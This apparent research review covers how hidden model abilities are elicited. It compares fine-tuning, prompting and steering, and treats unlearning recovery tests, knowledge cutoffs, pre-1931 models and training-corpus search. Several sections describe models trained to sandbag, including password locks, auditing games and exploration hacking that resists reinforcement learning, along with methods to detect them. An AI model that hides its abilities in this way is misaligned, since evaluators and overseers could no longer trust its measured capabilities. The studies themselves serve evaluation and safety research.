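Fine-tuning is expensive, and outside evaluators often cannot do it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a more resistant version based on circuit breaking, the method O'Brien and colleagues used as a safeguard.

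On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability in both versions, but steering failed. In programming, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant models. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

Fine-tuning can also improve models that are not hiding any ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Fine-tuning on a single worked example from the relevant test restored the performance of both underperforming models. But the other models sometimes gained about 10 percentage points as well, and even with fine-tuning the second team classified only two of the five correctly.

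One of the hiding models underperformed on only one test, and fine-tuning it on other tests barely changed its score on that one. This is compatible with the broad transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found, because their locks covered every subject they tested. Taylor and colleagues also saw strong transfer in the model that underperformed broadly. When they fine-tuned the selective model on the test itself, its score rose by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the size of a gain from fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding.

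### Testing on facts that nobody has retaught

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test of unlearning whose answers a model cannot learn from the fine-tuning data.

They divided each of several sets of facts into five groups of 157. They applied an unlearning method to each whole set, fine-tuned the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. The facts include that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. Relearning the first fact doesn't help a model date the second, so if it gets the second right, the date must still have been in its weights.

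The measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

with both accuracies taken on the fifth group. Fine-tuning the original model too allows for any benefit from practising the question format.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One lowers the probability of the facts, another disrupts the model's activations when it processes text about them, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning did little damage to other abilities. In one experiment, they strengthened the unlearning until the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and they still recovered most of its accuracy on the unlearned dates.

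Most of the knowledge had survived, although the 88% slightly overstates how much, because both accuracies include correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

### Why the facts must be independent

The test is valid only if the four groups give no clue to the fifth. If two differently worded questions ask for the same fact, and one is in the four groups and the other in the fifth, a model that did not know the fact could learn it from the first question and use it on the second. The researchers would mistake this for hidden knowledge. To prevent this, Deeb and Roger cut a set of questions about hazardous subjects from 3,260 to 785 by removing similar questions and those that depend on a shared skill. The method does not suit abilities such as programming, because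 practice on some problems helps with others.

The researchers could check independence directly for one set of facts, which paired invented names with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people was fine-tuned on four groups of the facts and scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, compared with 25% for guessing. This model is a control that never learned the facts it was tested on. The real facts have no such control, because an ordinary model probably saw them in pretraining, so their independence rests on the researchers' judgement. A model pretrained on a corpus with those facts filtered out could provide one.

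### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The invented birthdays also behaved differently after unlearning. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was also below 35%, close to that of the model that had never seen the birthdays. The third method, which disrupts activations, again left most of the facts recoverable.

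Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse. Real facts have also usually appeared in many documents, which may lead the model to store them more firmly, but their experiment does not test this. They used only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result depends on its details. In an earlier version of the set, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the unlearned information did come back.

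Another experiment suggests that recovery was low because the facts had really been removed. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect fine-tuned facts that are still in the model.

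Studies that test unlearning on facts planted by fine-tuning may overstate how thorough it is. Facts planted during pretraining, such as the biographies in *Hubble*, would be a better test.

### The two groups side by side

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the fine-tuning text is unrelated to it, as with O'Brien and colleagues' safeguarded models. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used unlearning to cut two chat models' accuracy on biology questions from 65–70% to 7–14%. Fine-tuning on general web text brought accuracy back to 60–71%.

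The scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often failed to give any answer. Even before fine-tuning, then, the models did not look like ones that lacked the knowledge.

| | Never learned | Learned, then suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score, with guessing at 25% | 24% for O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, with the answer options scored separately | 7–14% for Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models |
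| Data needed to catch up | 85 million tokens of biology (Shilov and colleagues) | 13 million tokens of biology (Shilov and colleagues); from one example to a few hundred for password-locked models |
| Whether untouched facts return | No: 31% at best on invented birthdays (Deeb and Roger) | Yes, for facts from pretraining: at least 88% of the original model's accuracy (Deeb and Roger) |

Only the two token counts come from models of the same size that relearned the same text. The other entries come from different models and subjects, so the contrast between the columns is more reliable than the exact figures.

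### Whether artificial suppression is too easy to undo

Researchers built most of these suppressed models on purpose, and deliberate suppression may be easier to undo than a natural failure to use knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection about their own models. They had trained the models to give good answers whenever the password appeared, so those answers may have been unusually easy to elicit.

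Their reply includes an experiment with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some of these models were locked from the start of training. They needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

In an Alignment Forum post, Roger and Greenblatt consider a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. Those abilities might be harder to restore than a password-locked model's, because the model would have to work out good answers it had never practised and might also influence how it generalises from the fine-tuning examples. They still expect about 100 ideal examples to close most of the gap on a task as narrow as competition maths. They concede that password locks are not a very good stand-in for ordinary models that merely fail to show what they know.

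The synthetic biographies support that concession. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model had stored almost every fact, but after fine-tuning it could answer few questions about people outside the fine-tuning data. Their experiment has the same form as Deeb and Roger's test, and an evaluator relying on that test would conclude that the model had never learned the facts. A model that recovers facts left out of the fine-tuning data almost certainly had them already, but one that doesn't may still have stored them in a way that this kind of fine-tuning cannot reach.

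More recent work has made suppression more durable. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform. The models kept underperforming through reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their performance. Lee, Foote and colleagues went further by training a fresh network to copy a model that had undergone unlearning. The copy had never held the missing knowledge, which would explain why it relearned the subject much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

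They also tried starting the copy from a partly randomised version of the unlearned model's weights. The more they randomised the weights, the more slowly the copy relearned, and in Korean the relationship was roughly linear. There is thus a continuous range between a suppressed model and one that never learned, and a diagnostic with only two verdicts needs a cutoff somewhere in that range.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish concealed knowledge from removed knowledge by reading a model's activations, without fine-tuning. The readout detected answers that a model withheld because of a prompt, training to underperform, or circuit breaking. After unlearning, it detected no more than it did for items the model had never known. One of the unlearning methods was RMU, which disrupts activations. Deeb and Roger also tested RMU, and in their study at least 88% of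 the accuracy on pretrained facts came back. An evaluator who used only the readout could therefore mistake recoverable facts for ones the model had never learned.

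## Knowledge cutoffs as natural experiments

Researchers who filter a corpus or suppress a capability have to train a model themselves. Knowledge cutoffs offer a cheaper comparison, because almost every existing model has one. A model cannot have been trained on reports of an event that happened after its pretraining corpus ended, so later facts can serve as unknowns. Earlier facts are only possible knowns, because a particular fact may have been missing from the corpus or the model may not have learned it. This is a natural experiment because dates, rather than researchers, determine which facts fall into each group.

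The comparison works only if the cutoff date is right, the older and newer questions are otherwise alike, and the answers are hard to guess. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from dated news stories, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713. They rejected questions such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021, which a model could answer without reading any news from that year.

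### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of a given source may end much earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and tested models whose training data they could inspect.

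Models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, were best at predicting Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the corpus's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama corpus includes a copy from March 2023, yet the model trained on it was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, whose new releases still contain many old pages. The programs that remove duplicates had missed copies with small differences.

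Pęzik and colleagues looked for the boundary in the models' answers instead. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, ordered the scores by event date, and used an algorithm to find sudden drops.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
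| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, 11 models from nine developers show a drop in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause, such as harder questions from that point on, seems more likely than nine developers changing their data in the same fortnight.

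Refusals can also lower a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after its last drop. Developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data covered them, so a low score on these questions may reflect that training as well as a lack of knowledge.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

If a model was trained on a benchmark's problems, it should do better on those published before its cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects contest programming problems and records when each appeared. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 on the first attempt but almost none of those from September. On problems from other contest sites, scores changed little from month to month.

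The drop alone does not prove that the model had seen the earlier problems, because contests can become harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) checks this by comparing problems that appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with those that did not. GPT-4 did better on the GitHub problems from before its cutoff, but this association disappeared for later problems. The model did worse on harder problems in both periods.

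Another solution is to use models with later cutoffs as a control, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does. Those models could have read all the problems, so a change in their scores reflects a change in difficulty. The estimate is

advantage = (target model's accuracy before − after) − (control models' accuracy before − after)

where "before" and "after" refer to the target model's cutoff. For one version of DeepSeek-V3 the advantage was 5.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. It was larger at two arbitrary dates in spring 2024 than at the model's own cutoff in July, so the paper does not count it as a detection.

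The wording of the questions can also determine whether a drop appears. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when models had to fill in missing words in mathematics and physics abstracts, scores fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set of three models and 0.7 to 2.3 points in another. Rewording the LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the drop there.

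Zhang, Dev and colleagues then took 40 papers they knew were in OLMo 2's training data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. A drop after the cutoff therefore seems to depend largely on memorized wording, and a model can be trained on the source of a question without showing any drop.

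In some subjects, the right answers change over time. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their knowledge cutoffs than on the full set. The paper attributes the drop to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the scores cannot show how much each contributed.

Cutoffs can also distort comparisons between models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. Large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones, but the gap was 8.9% on 94 questions that the market settled after every model's cutoff. Much of the 35.8% gap apparently came from outcomes that were in the large models' training data.

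### When old and new texts look different

Texts from different periods differ in vocabulary and subject matter, which can make a test of familiarity look much better than it is. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examines tests that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. WikiMIA, a common dataset for judging these tests, contains Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, and pages from after the start of 2023, which cannot have been.

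Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these pages, without using a language model. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the older pages. The best published test, which did use a language model, identified 43.2%. Just checking whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%. *Leak It* (2026) repeated the experiment and also found the two groups almost perfectly separable by their words.

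Choosing texts from just before and after the cutoff reduces the problem but does not remove it. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 and found that the later ones were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference template. It is safer to split texts from the same period at random before training, as *Hubble* did with its planted passages.

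### talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

Ordinary models have recent cutoffs, so they have read about almost everything a researcher might want to test. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

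They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

The twins' training texts differ in quality as well as date. The old text had to be scanned, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In separate experiments, models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Some of talkie's remaining disadvantage may therefore come from scanning errors.

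To see how unexpected later events were to talkie, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. They measured

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the description. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure doesn't separate new events from new words, so a routine event described in modern vocabulary could also score highly.

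In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They trained pairs of models in several sizes, one on old text and one on modern text, and gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each prompt included several random Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. On a chart whose scale stops at 25%, the old-text models were far below the modern ones, but they improved slowly with more training.

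The old-text models solved only problems that needed one simple line of code, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the formula and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. This is weak evidence, because the model had 100 chances to make a one-character change.

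talkie also knows things it should not. The researchers filtered its corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. It also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through modern documents with the wrong date or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

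### Checking where old-text models stop

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic test for leakage. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. The benchmark contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. For each model trained on old text, surprise at the events began to rise around the model's cutoff, while Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, showed no such rise.

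They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. Under the strict standard, an answer had to include the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the information.

| Model | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, relaxed |
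|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low scores on later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. The best version of TypewriterLM recalled about one in 16 of the events from before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, the one later event it got right under the strict standard would suggest that about 16 had leaked. The chat version of talkie scored zero on the same measure, even though Levine and colleagues had already found leaks in talkie.

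Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to misdated journal volumes. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date every volume of a journal by the year the first one appeared, so the filter had admitted a later volume of a US report on mineral resources that began in 1882 and a later volume of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

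Catalogue dates were also unreliable in a Polish project. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched a corpus of texts up to 1918 for modern words, publishers' notices and years after 1918, then checked where the files came from. This source check turned up 13 scans from a library of modern editions, none of which had a suspicious catalogue date. The search for later years also produced false alarms, such as a 1908 loan due to end in 1968.

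Some projects train a series of models with different cutoffs, which allows a more direct check. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT, built for financial forecasting, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that date. When an event falls between the cutoffs of two versions, the earlier version should assign lower probability to text about it than the later one does. If it doesn't, either later facts have leaked into the earlier corpus or the later model has not learned them.

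Liu (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*. Most of the books had no publication date, so for the first version of the corpus Liu dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model, given a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, predicted the next reign.

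After re-dating the books, Liu trained a new model with 983 million parameters and tested it on a history of 1645–1911 that scholars compiled in the twentieth century. The model's surprise, measured relative to that of an ordinary modern model, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Four other modern models showed almost no change between the two periods.

Liu then trained two smaller models on identical corpora, except that one also included later court records and some late books. The added text made up only 2.7% of the corpus but removed about half of the extra surprise. The two models began to differ at the 1820s, where the added court records start. The original corpus therefore thins out around 1820, two decades before its nominal cutoff.

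A third model, trained without books from the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), helps show the effect of style. Neither it nor the model with the 1840 cutoff was trained on the later records, but the third model's surprise at events after 1840 was 17% higher. Liu attributes this to its lack of exposure to official Qing prose. Even the corrected corpus contained some late material, including notes from 1914 and 1921, and none of the tests on the model revealed it.

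### Why a date is a weak limit on skills

Most skills are much older than the tests that measure them. The Roman historian Suetonius described Julius Caesar using the cipher in the Python problem, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places away, and English translations of Suetonius long predate 1931. George Boole published his algebra of logic in the mid-1800s. A large collection of old books and journals probably contains both ideas, along with a lot of arithmetic and algebra, which would help explain why talkie's numeracy is close to its twin's.

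If fine-tuning taught talkie to write Python, the gain would reflect both new and existing abilities. The syntax would be new, but the model might already be able to reverse a calculation or follow a rule step by step. LittleLearner reduces this problem by limiting the corpus by school level.

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious proposal. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had already developed the geometry that Einstein needed. A success would be remarkable, but researchers would still have to find out which parts of the theory were already in the training text.

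Low scores can also mislead, because modern tests are written in modern English. Luo and colleagues removed questions on modern topics from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TypewriterLM's score hardly changed. When they rewrote the remaining questions in older prose, its score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL, a model trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. A model trained on old text may therefore score low partly because it handles the language of the test poorly.

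### How instruction tuning lets later knowledge in

Developers use instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, to make a base model answer questions and hold conversations. Most available examples for this tuning are modern. A model pretrained only on old text could learn from them facts from after its cutoff, as well as modern vocabulary and ideas of how an assistant should behave.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's responses, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can influence a model without writing any of the training text, because its preferences determine which of the model's own answers become more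 likely. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Rewarding correct answers could also make the model more likely to repeat any facts from after the cutoff that had leaked into pretraining.

The chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of the earlier events under the strict standard, compared with 2.9% for the base model. Much of the gain is probably elicitation rather than new learning, since the base model had never learned to answer questions. Strict recall of later events stayed at zero, which suggests that talkie learned few modern facts from the tuning. But Claude can also supply many facts about history before 1931, and talkie could have learned some of them from the conversations. The cutoff can't be used to detect this, because a fact about 1850 could have come from either an old book or Claude.

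Luo and colleagues restricted the tuning data much more tightly. Every word in a response had to come from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This keeps most modern facts out of the responses, though modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples. The restriction also made the responses somewhat worse. A judge preferred the better version of TypewriterLM in 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller old-text model tuned on freely written modern responses.

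*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) argues that the knowledge cutoff has to hold in the system people use as well as in the base model. It also notes that no available model differs from an old-text model only in its cutoff. To study fine-tuning, researchers could get closer to that comparison by tuning talkie and its modern twin on the same old examples, without a modern judge, and testing both models before and after tuning.

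## Searching published pretraining corpora for task knowledge

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can search it for facts and skills, including those older than the knowledge cutoff.

### What a full release contains

Many developers publish only a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can then run the model, fine-tune it or train probes on it, but nobody outside the company can search its training text. A full release adds that text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can then find where a fact appears in the text and test checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on that passage.

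*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) lists Pythia, OLMo, LLM360, SmolLM and NVIDIA's models as families released with their training data. Mun and colleagues (2026) chose Pythia and Olmo 3 for their corpus search. These are among the few families that offer base models in several sizes along with checkpoints and training data.

Tests on the weights alone are a poor substitute for searching the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on benchmark problems. A detector then scored 91.5% at telling these problems from unseen ones, where guessing would score 50%. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector's score was close to 50%, although the model's benchmark scores had risen further. A search of the fine-tuning data would still have found the problems.

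### Searching for exact strings

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to read through for every query, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes it in advance with a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every stretch of text that runs from some position to the end. For the string "aabaca", the sorted list is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. Every occurrence of a search term begins one of these stretches, and sorting puts the matching stretches next to each other. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and gets four. The same method works on words. The index takes 7 bytes per token, covers four public corpora totaling about 5 trillion tokens, and can count a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

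OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this index to a model's responses. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the response that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the passages that are least likely by chance, which favours long ones with rare words.
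3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives an example in which a model writes about the singer Celine Dion. The matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song".

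Suppose researchers want to know whether the model had read that Dion won Eurovision in 1988. Neither match is enough to tell, because the first names neither Dion nor the contest, and the second could come from an article about another singer. Each match runs as far as the training text allows, so the break after "1988" also means that no document contains the model's exact sentence. The researchers could next use infini-gram to find documents that contain "Dion", "Eurovision" and "1988" together, and read them. They would count a biography that says she won the contest that year, but not a shop's page that lists one of her albums beside a recording of the 1988 contest.

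### Searching for people, places and things

Documents often refer to the same thing by different names. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore used entity linking, in which a program assigns each person, place or organisation in a text to a standard identifier. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and the answer, Florence.

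These counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and a public corpus, answered about 25% of trivia questions with 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest matching documents, so the rarer questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model after deleting all the matching documents for a sample of questions. On the questions that had many matching documents before the deletion, it did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus.

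A match of this kind is still only a rough sign that a document contains the answer. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Gottesman and colleagues improved the method for Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks with entity linking and a program that identifies what phrases like "the team" refer to. Their index distinguishes Buffalo the city from Buffalo the American football team. It retrieved more correct passages than string searches did for 66–80% of the 1,000 entities tested, and at least 97% of the passages it retrieved were correct. When a string search also included each entity's nicknames and ignored capitalization, as few as 27% of the passages it retrieved were correct. However, their corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens, and most web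 text lacks Wikipedia's carefully chosen links.

### Tracing influence on an answer

A model may have learned how to solve a problem from documents that mention neither the problem nor its answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such documents with influence functions, the method Dai and colleagues used to find indirect evidence for grammar. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by how much each one raised the probability of the model's response.

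For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents more often showed a method. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents always included some that explained the calculation in code or mathematics.

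Ranking the whole corpus by its influence on one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also found that a document's influence on one slope question strongly predicted its influence on others, as expected if the model had learned a general method.

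### Foreign languages in "English" corpora

Researchers had been surprised that models thought to be trained only on English could handle other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched six supposedly English corpora with a program that identifies languages. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Other languages always made up a small percentage of the text, but models generally did better in those that appeared more often. The relationship was strongest for RoBERTa. They conclude that the models had not learned these languages from English alone. They did not retrain any models without the foreign text, so the evidence is correlational.

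Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, took that further step for translation. Google had not deliberately included translation examples in the training data for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The researchers had access to that data and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering English and 44 other languages. They then trained smaller models with and without the documents containing these pairs. The table shows how well the smaller models translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with a human translation.

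| Model size | Documents with translations | Score without examples in the prompt | Score with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Kept | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| 1 billion parameters | Removed | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | Kept | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | Removed | 22.2 | 27.4 |

The translations had made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They mattered less to the larger model, but its scores still fell.

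The search also showed that many documents labelled translations with the language's own name, such as "Français:", whereas researchers normally prompted PaLM with English names such as "French:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to labels in the language itself, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on another 100-point scale, mostly because it now answered in the right language. The improvement came purely from elicitation, since the model had no further training. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference.

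Later work shows which bilingual text matters for translation. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed all documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the corpus, and the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with direct translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that merely switched between languages raised it to 12.4. Reasoning in other languages hardly changed in any version, so how much these documents matter depends on the skill being tested.

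### Benchmark problems and reinforcement learning

Searches could also help explain why random rewards improve some models at mathematics. Wu and colleagues could only infer that Qwen had seen the test problems, because Alibaba has not published the corpus. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this exposure explains the improvement. It argues that its training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math because they came from datasets missing from the model's published list of sources. This is weak evidence, because web pages in the corpus could have contained the same problems.

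Benchmark problems leaked into pretraining data can affect how much a model appears to gain from post-training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without such problems. The leak had little visible effect on scores by the end of pretraining, but the effect reappeared after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and inflated scores by up to 4 points.

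OLMo's training data is published, so researchers can search it for the text responsible for a model's behavior. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with random rewards to two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more selective data. The results differed even though both checkpoints learned from exactly the same responses and rewards, so the cause must lie in the checkpoints themselves. Researchers can look for it in the mid-training data.

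Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data for Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The copies were in the reinforcement learning data, so a higher ZebraLogic score after that stage could partly reflect training on the test puzzles. The developers have since corrected the error. For studying reinforcement learning on its own, *Olmo 3* (2025) provides a separate set of training problems, from which the developers removed any overlap they detected with the pretraining and mid-training text.

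### Matches that a search misses

Checks for overlap usually compare strings, so they can miss the same content written in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They converted texts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar content, then had a language model judge the closest pairs. They found equivalents of all the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard method of removing test problems caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

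Some matches contain ordinary programming knowledge. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common task that many programmers have written about. A page explaining how to do this may not be a leak in the usual sense, but the model could still have learned from it how to solve the exercise before fine-tuning.

Copied code is hard to trace when its variables have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. Each new name interrupts a match and leaves short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Translation also hides matches. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their factual questions in Spanish or Portuguese documents.

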